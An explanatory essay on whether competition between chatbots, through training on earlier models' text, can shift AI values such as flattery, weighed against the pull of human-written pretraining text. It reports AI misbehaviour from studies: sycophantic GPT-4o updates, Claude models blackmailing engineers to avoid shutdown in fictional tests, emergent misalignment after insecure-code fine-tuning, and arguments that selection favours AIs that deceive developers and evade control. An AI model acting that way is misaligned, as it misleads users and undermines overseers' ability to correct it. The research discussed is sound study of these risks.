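# Does human training text limit selection-driven change in AI values?

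## How could competition between AI models change the values of later ones?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and the companies behind them compete for users. Users notice that some models flatter them, some refuse many requests, and some lean to one side on political questions. If people prefer models with a certain tendency, those models get more use and their text spreads further. Developers then train later models partly on text that earlier ones wrote. Competition might therefore gradually change the tendencies of AI models in general, even if no company intends it. People disagree about how strong this effect is. One reason to think it is weak is that each new model learns mainly from human writing.

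A trait is a stable tendency in a model's behaviour that researchers can measure. To measure flattery, for instance, they can ask a chatbot to judge the same poem twice, once for a user who claims to have written it and once for a user who claims no stake in it, and compare the verdicts. A model's values are the traits that people care about morally, such as honesty. Maarten Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that language models have no goals of the kind that evolved creatures have. He may well be right, but a model can have traits and values in this sense without wanting anything.

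### From text to chatbot to successor

A developer starts with pretraining. It gathers a very large body of text from web pages, books and computer code (the pretraining corpus) and adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers (its weights) until the model predicts that text well. The resulting model can continue a recipe or a quarrel equally well, but it isn't yet an assistant.

Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI says it trains the pretrained model further on a broad set of ideal responses. Developers also score answers the model writes and train it to give more answers like the high-scoring ones. Users can affect the scores. For example, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks on ChatGPT's replies as a training signal.

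Then the company deploys the model. Its text ends up in emails, product reviews, homework and software, and some of it reaches the public web. When the same company or a rival gathers a corpus for the next model, it collects some of that text. A generation is one such round, in which new models learn partly from what earlier models produced. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), a mathematical model of human and AI populations, puts a cycle of training and deployment at three months to a year, so one human generation spans 25 to 120 AI generations. Many releases are smaller than a full round. Willison notes that the version of GPT-4o inside ChatGPT had gone through five major updates by May 2025, and OpenAI describes such updates as post-training on top of a pretrained model.

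### Three conditions for natural selection

Evolution by natural selection doesn't need genes. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants leave more descendants than others. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, an early and influential statement of the worry, Dan Hendrycks (2023) argued that AI systems will meet all three.

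One chatbot might praise whatever its users show it, while a rival is blunter. Hendrycks expects a lot of this variation between AI models, because armies, firms and private users want different things from AI. But *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) points out that models which all minimise their errors on the same training data tend to converge, so a population of them loses variety unless someone restores it.

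Differential success is also easy to imagine. Because users like praise, a flattering model could gain market share and then write more of the AI text in circulation. It would also earn more money for its maker, and competitors would study it. Hendrycks compares this with ordinary products, where competitors copy a popular app. He lists flattery among the traits that could spread this way, since a model that only appears useful may win as many customers as one that is useful.

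The inheritance condition causes trouble because it is so easy to meet. For Hendrycks, it holds as long as developers copy earlier systems, train on their output or let them influence later ones in any way. He applies this even to models trained from scratch, because developers reuse successful architectures, datasets and training environments. Some resemblance between generations is enough for selection to operate, but how much selection changes models depends on how much they inherit. A few generations of market success could change chatbots a good deal if each successor took over nearly all of the flattering chatbot's manner, but hardly anyone would notice the change if it took over only a thousandth.

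There is also a dispute about what gets selected. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) compares the training of a single model to the growth of an embryo, and places selection among whole models that companies keep, fine-tune, imitate or abandon. Boudry quotes the technologist Eric Drexler for a different view: selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, and whole systems face no struggle for survival. Dalla Riva is cautious about how far the biological analogy extends. The standard equations of population genetics apply only if the criterion for success stays stable for a while and engineers don't change the objective, and Dalla Riva finds those assumptions more plausible in small laboratory populations than in the commercial market for language models.

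### The case that selection will shape AI values

Hendrycks concludes from the three conditions that, over many rounds of competition, the most influential AI systems will be selfish. By this he means that they will behave in ways that spread their own information to the detriment of other people, whether or not anything in them intends it. He argues that companies and armies under competitive pressure will adopt whichever agents work best, and that agents with looser constraints have more options. In his example, an AI ordered not to get caught breaking the law can do everything that an AI ordered never to break it can, plus some profitable things that the other can't. Careful developers don't remove the problem, since less careful ones can outcompete them.

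In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels extended the argument in a PNAS paper on what they call evolvable AI, systems whose components and learning rules can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. The abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction as farmers do with cattle, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. The ecosystem scenario can lead to cheating and parasitism, which even very simple self-copying programs evolve in experiments.

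Müller and his co-authors do not think breeding AI is safe. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains why. Farmers bred animals for traits that did not affect whether farmers could control them, but AI developers breed for cognitive ability, and a more capable system is better able to deceive its developers. Imperfect control also favours systems that evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

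The philosopher Boudry is the most persistent critic of this line of argument. *The Selfish Machine*, his reply to Hendrycks with Simon Friederich, argues that AI development so far resembles domestication, and that selfishness is a serious danger only if AI systems go feral and reproduce without supervision. Müller and his co-authors answered that many parties do the selecting, and that a company may want a docile model while downstream platforms select for engagement. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts that this happens but denies that it amounts to blind evolution. He notes that thousands of medieval farmers shaped crops without any central plan, and that this was still breeding. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) objects that breeders of complex AI can judge only outward behaviour, and so will miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry responds that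 dog breeders never saw their dogs' genes either.

The disagreement matters more for how dangerous evolved AI could become than for whether later chatbots will be more flattering. Chatbot developers copy rival products and respond to user ratings, so selection in that market is mostly like breeding, with a very large number of breeders. Flattery can spread under those conditions. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest that regulators ask "Can this system become a lineage?" as well as how capable it is. They want an assessment to cover, among other things, what persists from one version to the next, which is the right thing to examine for flattery in chatbots.

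Much of the formal work in this area assumes a mechanism by which competition changes values. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated populations of models that each hold a set of beliefs. Every belief has a test score and a separate real value, and a belief is deceptive if it scores well but does harm. Models that do better on the test leave more offspring. When score and real value are unrelated, a quarter of all beliefs are deceptive at the start and about 35 percent are after selection. When the two match perfectly, none are. Selection on a poor test therefore makes deceptive beliefs more common in this simulation, but each child in this basic version is an exact copy of its parent, and no developer of language models makes successors that way.

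### The argument from the corpus

The opposing argument can grant that models vary and that some succeed more than others. It attacks inheritance. In numbered steps, each with the question that would test it:

1. Each new model rebuilds most of its traits from its pretraining corpus. (How much of a model's character does come from that text, and how much from post-training?)
2. Humans wrote most of the corpus. (How much of the training data do AI models now write?)
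3. The success of any one deployed model changes only a small part of the corpus. (How far can selection move later models at a given share of AI text?)
4. Selection among deployed models therefore has little leverage over their successors. (Does learning from many sources really weaken selection, as cultural attraction theory holds for human traditions? Do small shifts add up when models learn from earlier models' text over several generations? And by what other routes do traits reach successors?)

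The argument relies on an effect that can be called corpus stabilization, in which a large, mostly human corpus pulls each new model back towards the same traits. Suppose a flattering model captures half the market this year. Next year's models are still trained on centuries of human letters, reviews and arguments, in which people sometimes praise one another and often quarrel. The flattering model's output makes up only a small part of the training text. Next year's models therefore start out about as flattering as this year's did before anyone's preferences had any effect, and the competition starts over from roughly the same place.

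This argument depends on how much of the training text humans write, and it can fail in several independent ways. The share of AI text may grow until human writing no longer dominates. The text from which a model learns how to behave may also be a small, unusual part of the corpus, such as dialogues between a user and an assistant, and AI models may write most of that part even if they write little of the corpus overall.

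Post-training is perhaps the most obvious weak point in any limit set by human text. Dalla Riva distinguishes two environments that act on a line of models. In the first, training rewards whatever helps predict the next word. In the second, companies use benchmarks and user preferences to choose which models to keep and build on, and these can reward traits that barely affect next-word prediction. Post-training brings some of that second pressure into the model. To the extent that it instills a trait like flattery, the amount of human text the model learned from earlier makes little difference.

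### Three ways for flattery to spread

If chatbots flatter much more ten years from now than they do today, that would be value drift, a lasting change in models' values across generations, whatever its cause. Competition for users might cause this change, but it can also happen without competition.

Competition between AI models could change the values of later ones through selection. If users prefer a flattering model to a blunt one, the flattering model writes more of the AI text that later models learn from, and those models pick up its tone. This change is due to selection if it would disappear when both models had equal shares of the market.

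Sampling drift needs no such preference. Each generation learns from a finite sample of text, which may by chance contain few blunt book reviews. The next model then writes fewer of them, and the following sample may contain none, so that kind of bluntness disappears. Drift has no consistent direction, so it could equally have made the chatbots ruder. Biologists call the equivalent process genetic drift. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) compares it to the way rare surnames die out in small villages, and shows that a simple learner retrained on its parent's output follows the biologists' standard equations exactly. The expected diversity after t generations is H₀ × (1 − 1/n)^t, where H₀ is the initial diversity (the chance that two randomly drawn items differ) and n is the number of samples per generation. On average, a lineage loses one percent of its diversity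 per generation with 100 samples, and almost none with a million.

Learner bias pushes change in a particular direction. Suppose that, because of how they learn and generate text, models always write slightly more flattering prose than the prose they learned from. Each generation would then be a little more flattering than the last, even if every chatbot had the same number of users and the samples were very large. Gilestro measured departures of this general kind, though not for flattery. Networks that generate sequences spread probability onto items they had never seen, while an image-generating network concentrated on its most common outputs. Gilestro could reproduce both results by adding a constant bias to sampling drift.

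An experiment can tell these causes apart if it includes a population without selection. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had twenty agents work on arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. Agents lost money for wrong answers in one market and for every word fragment they produced in another. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt, using rewritten versions of a successful agent's prompt. In a neutral population, the researchers removed two agents at random each round and copied others at random.

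| Population | Accuracy in round 1 | Accuracy in round 25 | Founding lineages left (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% | 94% | 5.1 |
| Output costs money | 37% | 10% | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 6.7 |

In the neutral row, two thirds of the founding lineages died out by chance alone, which is sampling drift. Accuracy also rose by 29 points, although nothing rewarded it. With only ten runs that rise was not statistically significant, but Pilgrim and colleagues could not rule out a bias in how the model rewrites prompts, which would be a form of learner bias. As much as half of the top row's climb to 94 percent may therefore have had a source other than the market, which the top row alone would not show. The collapse to 10 percent was clearly due to selection, even though nobody in that market paid for wrong answers. Short answers were cheap, and short answers to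 long multiplications tend to be wrong. Flattery could spread in the same way, alongside another trait that users reward, such as warmth.

However, the experiment has no equivalent of human training text. Everything that distinguishes a new agent comes from one parent's prompt, so the experiment shows what selection can do when inheritance is strong.

Competition between model versions has already favoured flattery. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger as well as praising them. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI had trained too heavily on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but users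 liked it in trials against the existing version, and the company released it. This fits a general result in Lo and Zhao's *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), which proves that, in its model of self-improving agents, a wider search for improvements only speeds up the approach to the wrong behaviour when the measure of success is wrong, even as the measured score rises.

OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, after three days. Boudry would call that domestication, and it shows that a developer can select against a trait as quickly as users select for it. But the episode also poses a problem for the argument from the corpus. User approval made a widely used model more flattering through post-training and a product trial, without any of the model's text first entering a later corpus. The company's decision, rather than the human writing in the training data, reversed the change.

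## How much of a model's character comes from its pretraining text?

The sycophantic ChatGPT update is evidence against the first premise of the argument from the corpus, that a model's traits come mostly from pretraining text. A weaker version of the premise might still be true, in which post-training only selects among tendencies that pretraining supplied. The premise might also be true of only some traits.

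### The persona selection model

The best-developed account of the weaker form is *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It argues that to predict the next word of a novel, a speech or a forum quarrel, a model needs some representation of the people in it. Suppose a story says that Linda has asked David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. To continue it plausibly, the model has to represent both David's ambition and his friendship with Linda. Pretraining therefore leaves a model able to imitate a huge range of characters, or personas, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems.

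Post-training then uses dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant. On this account, it narrows down which characters from pretraining the Assistant resembles and refines the result, rather than building the Assistant from nothing. Each training example is evidence about what sort of person would give that reply.

This explains some odd results. Researchers have fine-tuned models to slip security flaws into code that users asked for in good faith. The models then wrote about harming humans or taking over the world in conversations unrelated to code. Someone who sabotages a customer's software is more likely than most people to be malicious, so a model that infers the Assistant's character from these examples would act maliciously elsewhere too. When the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, supplying it isn't evidence that the Assistant is malicious, and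 the broader change doesn't appear.

Chatbots also show traces of characters that no developer would have chosen. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". When researchers began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a thought about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with a goal about paperclips, the stock example in writing about AI takeover. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips.

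Researchers can find patterns of activity inside a model that appear when it processes pretraining passages in which people flatter one another. When they artificially strengthen such a pattern, the Assistant flatters too. Another pattern, which separates the Assistant from other characters, already exists in pretrained models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. So chatbots probably learn how to flatter from human writing. But this doesn't determine how much they flatter, because the same text also includes blunt critics that post-training can select.

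Marks and colleagues don't know how complete their own model is. An assistant might contain goal-directed machinery that isn't part of any character, and one of their examples fits a competitive market well. If a developer trains an assistant to keep users engaged, it might learn a simple mechanism that switches to whichever character holds a given user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even if none of the characters had it as a goal. That trait would come from post-training, although the characters came from human writing.

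There is some evidence that post-training adds something to the pretrained model. In one test, the user's message says that a coin toss will decide between a harmless task and a very harmful one, and ends before giving the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued one such message with the side that led to the harmless task 88 percent of the time and with the other side 1 percent of the time. Across many versions of the test, the pretrained model it was built from typically gave the two sides about equal probability.

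The other doubt is whether the account will still hold with heavier post-training. Neural networks have learned superhuman chess and Go from random starting points through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. They had no human games to imitate, so their skill can't have come from a learned character. With enough reinforcement learning, a chatbot's behaviour might likewise depend little on its pretraining text. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and Marks and colleagues did not find their account a worse guide to assistants' behaviour over that year, though this is their impression from working with the systems, not a measurement.

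### Do models spring back towards the corpus?

Corpus stabilization would be stronger if models actively reverted to the behavior they learned in pretraining. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported a tendency of this kind, which it called elasticity, and tested for it in two ways.

Researchers fine-tuned three pretrained Llama models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and saved a copy after each third of the data. They then trained later copies on answers from earlier ones, to move them back towards their pretrained state, and earlier copies on answers from later ones, to move them forward. Training error was lower going back in every comparison. The errors were 0.159 going back and 0.202 going forward in one case, but other gaps were as small as 0.1719 against 0.1721. This is suggestive at most, since a lower error could also mean that the earlier copies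 wrote more predictable answers.

In the second test, which measured rebound, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The models trained on the largest number of positive reviews were the most positive at first, but their positivity fell fastest and furthest after a few negative examples. The decline then slowed, which the researchers take as a sign that the models were close to their pretrained state. The pattern was the same when the training data were safe and unsafe chatbot answers. Rebound was stronger in larger models and in models pretrained on more text.

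Their explanation is about the relative volume of data. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, and a model of limited size can't compress everything equally well. Ji and colleagues treat all the training data as one pool and ask what happens when a small new dataset joins it. Under certain assumptions about how the text is distributed, they derive that the model's fit to each older dataset worsens in inverse proportion to the size of that dataset:

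F ∝ |Dᵢ| × ΔKLᵢ

Here |Dᵢ| is the size of dataset i, ΔKLᵢ is how much further the model's predictions have moved from that dataset, and F is the same for all datasets. Springs joined end to end follow a law of the same form, with stiffness in place of dataset size. The same force acts on each spring, so a stiffer one stretches less. If the pretraining corpus is ten thousand times as large as the post-training data, a small disturbance reduces the model's fit to the post-training data ten thousand times as much as it reduces the fit to the corpus.

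Treating the training data as one pool leaves out the order of training, and that order may weaken the pull that the volume of human writing has on chatbots. Developers pretrain first and post-train last, and what a model learned last may count for more than its volume suggests. The rebound experiments also trained models on data that directly opposed their earlier fine-tuning, so it is hard to tell a return to the corpus from ordinary learning of the new examples. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that cost kept them from checking elasticity across the full course of pretraining and alignment.

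### What post-training can override

In other experiments, models' values changed quickly and with little training data. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models and repeatedly measured their stance on topics such as immigration and abortion. They trained a small Llama model on WildChat, a set of real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. It became 38 percentage points more likely to take a neutral stance on immigration, and nearly all of the change came in the first tenth of the training. The same model trained instead on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, became 15 points more likely to support immigration and hardly any more neutral.

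The pretraining corpus was identical in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. Bhatia and colleagues think the neutrality came from GPT-3.5, which often gave neutral replies or refused. If they are right, the new models picked up an earlier chatbot's manner from their post-training data. A later stage of training, on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, usually changed stances much less, because both answers in a pair tended to express the same values. When the researchers built pairs whose values clearly differed, this stage changed the models' stances too.

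*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is about political values. The team fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on survey answers typical of Democrats, of Republicans, or of mixtures of the two. Among the resulting models' answers that matched one party, the share that matched the Democrats ranged from 0 to 99 percent, depending on the mixture. When the team fine-tuned all the versions again in the same way, a roughly balanced mixture brought every one of them back to the middle. Training on pairs of better and worse answers left much more of the earlier lean in place. On questions that the training covered, the models' answers were also more lopsided than their training data, at least when the models answered without reasoning first. But the original lean came from fine-tuning, so its removal doesn't show how firmly a lean from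 pretraining would hold.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question more directly. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and post-training in which a model reads more documents similar to those used in pretraining. The researchers invented a world where AI clerks assign crews to trading ships, following a charter that says how to share the work fairly. A model with about 110 billion parameters read 190 million tokens (words or fragments of words) about clerks who follow the charter. It then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the crew required by the charter had also made the cheapest bid. In new cases where the charter required a different crew from the cheapest bidder, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time.

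The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones in which the clerk chose profit over the charter. The model's rate of following the charter fell to 13 percent, though it still recited and endorsed the charter in ordinary chat. The reverse experiment, which used documents about clerks who maximise profit, had a weaker effect. Profit-seeking fell from 92 to 46 percent, possibly because ordinary pretraining text had already familiarised the model with the profit motive. If so, the result is a small piece of evidence that pretraining text influences a model's character.

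If the amount of text determined a model's character, 164 examples would probably not have overridden 190 million tokens. But the charter existed only in documents that the researchers had generated, whereas human writing shows flattery and bluntness in an enormous variety of situations, which may make those traits harder to override. Pretraining also seems to matter most where post-training has gaps. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. The models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, but in the tests they acted on their own with software tools. The paper concluded that the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and defaulted to what AIs in such stories do.

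To change that expectation, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Anthropic reports that such documents work best when combined with examples. Training on documents that explain a model's intended values, then fine-tuning on good behaviour, cut misaligned actions from 68 to 5 percent in one Qwen model and from 54 to 7 percent in another, far more than either step did alone.

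Studies disagree somewhat about how long such effects last. Kutasov and colleagues found that the effects in their experiments survived reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues found that reinforcement learning weakened the effects in theirs, and they report that researchers at OpenAI found that the effects of midtraining tend to disappear when a model is later trained to reason. These results may be compatible, because Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness and so trained the model in the same direction as the documents, whereas the 164 examples trained it in the opposite direction.

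On this evidence, the first premise holds much better for some traits than for others. It holds poorly for flattery, because almost every chat gives a model an opportunity to flatter, users rate the results, and developers have plenty of examples for training a model to flatter more or less. The corpus should have more influence on behaviour that developers neither reward nor think to test.

### What happens when only the text about AI changes

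None of these experiments changed the bulk of pretraining. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained a set of models with 6.9 billion parameters in which only the text about AI systems differed. Each model read 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining and another 50 billion in midtraining. The researchers compared four main variants:

- The unfiltered model read the web text as it was.
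- The filtered model read a version without most discussion of AI or of menacing machines. A word list flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining data for removal, and repeats of other text filled the gap.
- The misaligned-text model read the unfiltered text plus about 1 percent of synthetic documents in which AIs behave badly when the stakes are high.
- The aligned-text model read the unfiltered text plus about 1 percent of synthetic documents in which AIs behave well in such situations.

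Other language models wrote the added documents as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and stories. The team tested the results with 4,174 questions about situations involving deception, sycophancy, power-seeking and similar problems. Each question offered an acceptable action and a misaligned one that would be useful to an AI with its own goals. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. Of the questions, 2,671 came from articles and similar sources, and the added documents covered situations like theirs. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

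The table shows the share of misaligned choices. The last column gives results on the article questions again after post-training, with an instruction telling the model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The table also includes four more models, which read the added documents only near the end of training.

| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
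|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned AIs, throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Misaligned AIs, midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Misaligned AIs, final 1% of training | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Aligned AIs, throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Aligned AIs, midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 14% |
| Aligned AIs, final 1% of training | 1% | 1% | 9% |

Documents about well-behaved AIs cut misaligned choices from 45 to 9 percent. The rate also fell from 40 to 6 percent on the textbook questions, which shows that the model hadn't just memorised answers to situations it had read about. If every token had equal influence, an extra 1 percent of text in which AIs always behave well would have lowered the rate from 45 percent to about 44.6. The actual fall was some eighty times larger. Most of the corpus has no bearing on what an AI should do when it designs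 its successor, so a small amount of text that does can have a large effect. Any calculation of how far AI-written text can shift later models therefore has to consider the text's influence on the trait as well as its quantity. Tice and colleagues also point to research on data poisoning, where a roughly constant number of documents could implant a behaviour regardless of the size of the corpus.

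However, picking answers at random would produce the misaligned choice half the time. The unfiltered model's rate of 45 percent was close to that, and a model without a firm tendency should be easy to move. Tice and colleagues emphasise that good examples worked much better than bad ones. Documents about badly behaved AIs raised the rate only to 51 percent, which is also near chance. But the same kind of document raised it to 74 percent when the model read it at the very end of training, so the smaller rise doesn't show that bad examples have little power.

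The filtered model gives the best estimate of the effect of ordinary text about AI, since its training included no added documents. Removing this text lowered misaligned choices from 45 to 31 percent before post-training, and from 34 to 28 percent after it. But the filter was crude and also removed a podcast transcript that mentioned "genocidal conflict" between humans and a similar species, so some of the difference may come from other missing text.

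Every model received the same post-training, which consisted of about two million example conversations followed by some 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. This narrowed the differences between the models but didn't remove them. The unfiltered model still made the misaligned choice 34 percent of the time, against 9 percent for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs throughout pretraining. Post-training barely improved that second model, and its rate rose to 13 percent without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. Tice and colleagues suggest that the safety examples in post-training dealt mainly with harmful requests from users, while their test questions dealt with an AI's own misconduct. This fits the idea that pretraining shapes a model's behavior in situations that post-training doesn't cover.

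Surprisingly, the model with bad examples throughout pretraining ended at 21 percent, well below the unfiltered model's 34, and it was lower with every instruction the team tried. Tice and colleagues offer one possible explanation from earlier research: a model that learns early to represent bad behaviour clearly may be easier to train out of it. Any explanation also has to account for timing, because models given the bad examples only near the end finished above the baseline, at 42 and 43 percent. Marks and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that descriptions of malign AIs make the finished assistant more malign, but it supports this only for late exposure. Exposure throughout pretraining had the opposite effect.

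Tice and colleagues also tested for elasticity by fine-tuning their finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, none of it related to alignment. If post-training had changed the models only superficially, this should have brought their pretrained tendencies back. The models stayed at roughly the levels they had reached after post-training. This result is compatible with the rebound experiment, because the film reviews used there opposed the earlier training and this data didn't. Together, the two findings suggest that further training moves models back towards the corpus only under fairly specific conditions.

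The large effect on high-stakes choices did not extend to character in general. Among the pretrained models, the added documents made little difference to scores for traits such as extraversion and agreeableness, and post-training removed most of the differences in darker traits such as narcissism. When the researchers later fine-tuned the models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, all of them became broadly misaligned, including those pretrained on good examples.

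Fiction also worked poorly. Classic novels rewritten to include a steadfast AI companion helped much less than documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. Anthropic's stories about admirable AIs did help, but Anthropic used larger models, and many of its stories described the character's reasons in detail. The team's results all come from small models and two-option questions, and it could afford only one training run per variant. Its post-training also did not include the reinforcement learning that leading companies now use.

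### Can text about a popular chatbot shape its successors?

The experiments used text about AIs in general, but an AI's name can also matter. Kutasov and colleagues put Claude Sonnet 4 through a fictional test in which an AI has a chance to sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Post-training had evidently tied some of the model's good conduct to its name. Training on descriptions alone can also tie a trait to a name. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model replied in German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

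A successful chatbot may influence later models through what people write about it. This is an inference from these findings, and none of the studies tested it. ChatGPT's sycophantic update prompted news stories and complaints. A later model pretrained on them can learn that ChatGPT flatters people, and perhaps that AI assistants in general do. This might affect a new version of ChatGPT because it shares the name, and a rival chatbot because it is also an AI assistant. Popular chatbots attract more commentary than obscure ones, so their traits would be overrepresented in the next models' pretraining text about assistants. Marks and colleagues say that information about earlier chatbots appears to influence the characters of current ones, but they give no measurement.

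The possibility matters because people write much of this commentary. A journalist's complaint about a flattering chatbot counts as human text in any estimate of the AI-written share of the corpus. But the complaint describes a trait of a deployed model, and it exists because that model was widely used. A corpus written almost entirely by people could therefore still carry the results of competition between chatbots into the next generation of models.

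The effect may well be small. Removing nearly all discussion of AI changed the finished model's misaligned choices by only six points, and discussion of any one chatbot is a fraction of the text removed. The direction of the effect is uncertain too. An article that mocks a sycophantic chatbot shows an assistant flattering people, but it also shows that readers dislike the flattery. Given the surprising result with bad examples throughout pretraining, years of complaints about flattery could conceivably make the fault easier to remove in post-training. Pretraining two models on corpora that differ only in their commentary about one named chatbot could settle the question. Tice and colleagues put the cost of training one of their models from start to finish at about $35,000.

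## Does learning from many sources weaken selection?

According to step 4 of the argument from the corpus, competition between deployed models has little effect on their successors, because each successor learns from so many other writers. Sceptics about natural selection in human culture made a similar argument in the 1990s. People rework the songs, recipes and beliefs they pick up from others, so a song's popularity in one generation might have little effect on the songs of the next. Defenders of cultural selection replied with mathematical models in which selection still shapes culture despite this reworking. But language models meet only some of the assumptions that these mathematical models make about learners.

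### Attraction in human culture

The anthropologist Dan Sperber set out the sceptical view in 1996, arguing that selection needs a low mutation rate, which human learning can't achieve. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, explain the idea with Cinderella. Hardly anyone retells the story word for word, but it survives because storytellers who garble it tend to restore the same memorable parts, such as the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother. Sperber called the forms that such changes converge on "attractors", and the tendency to converge on them is called "attraction".

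A child learning the word "red", for example, hears people use it for many different shades. According to Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, her colour vision draws her towards the particular red that is most noticeable to everyone, so she neither adopts the first shade as her standard nor averages them all. The meaning therefore stays the same for generations, however poor the examples are. Colour vision doesn't single out a shade of indigo in this way, and people's ideas of it vary more. In some places a familiar object, such as indigo-dyed cloth, keeps the meaning steady.

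Corpus stabilization is more like the cloth than like colour vision, because human writing serves as an outside reference. This works only while the reference stays the same. If dyers began to match their cloth to whatever people currently called indigo, the cloth and the meaning of the word could drift together. Similarly, if the corpus includes AI text, the corpus and chatbots' values could drift together.

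Attraction can also change a population without any selection. Claidière and colleagues imagine English speakers who borrow the Latin word "data" and at first pronounce it "dar-ta". Each use of either pronunciation leads to five more uses of the same one. But "day-ta" fits English better, so each "dar-ta" also leads to four uses of "day-ta", while each "day-ta" leads to an average of only 0.1 uses of "dar-ta". Even if "day-ta" starts as one use in a thousand, it makes up 86 percent of uses after 40 rounds. Neither pronunciation is better at reproducing itself, so the change comes entirely from how people alter what they hear.

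Claidière and colleagues conclude that selection is a special case of attraction, in which things mostly produce more of their own kind. Acerbi and Mesoudi prefer a narrower meaning, because the broad one counts any directional change as attraction. They reserve the word for changes that learners make to what they learn, and see attraction and selection as two ends of a continuum. Choosing a baby's name is close to the selection end, since parents mostly pick from existing names, and the story of Cinderella is close to the attraction end. The narrow meaning is the useful one for asking whether attraction outweighs selection.

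A trait can stay the same for generations without being copied accurately. Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021), in *Culture without copying or selection*, simulated populations in which each new item started from a randomly chosen predecessor and usually ended up closer to one central point. The populations became stable even though no item was a faithful copy and nothing favoured successful items. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, compares this kind of process to a faulty photocopier that darkens every page. If someone keeps copying the copies, the page eventually turns black, and the machine then copies it perfectly. So if chatbots' manners stop changing, the reason may be a learner bias that has already had its full effect, rather than human text.

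### Selection and transmission in the Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation that separates selection from everything else that changes a population's average. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it in this form:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is a parent's trait value and w is its relative fitness, meaning its contribution to the next generation divided by the average contribution. Δz is the average trait value of a parent's offspring minus the parent's own, and Δz̄ is the change in the population's average trait value. The selection term, Cov(w, z), is positive when parents with more of the trait contribute more to the next generation. The transmission term, E(w × Δz), is the average difference between parents and offspring, weighted by fitness.

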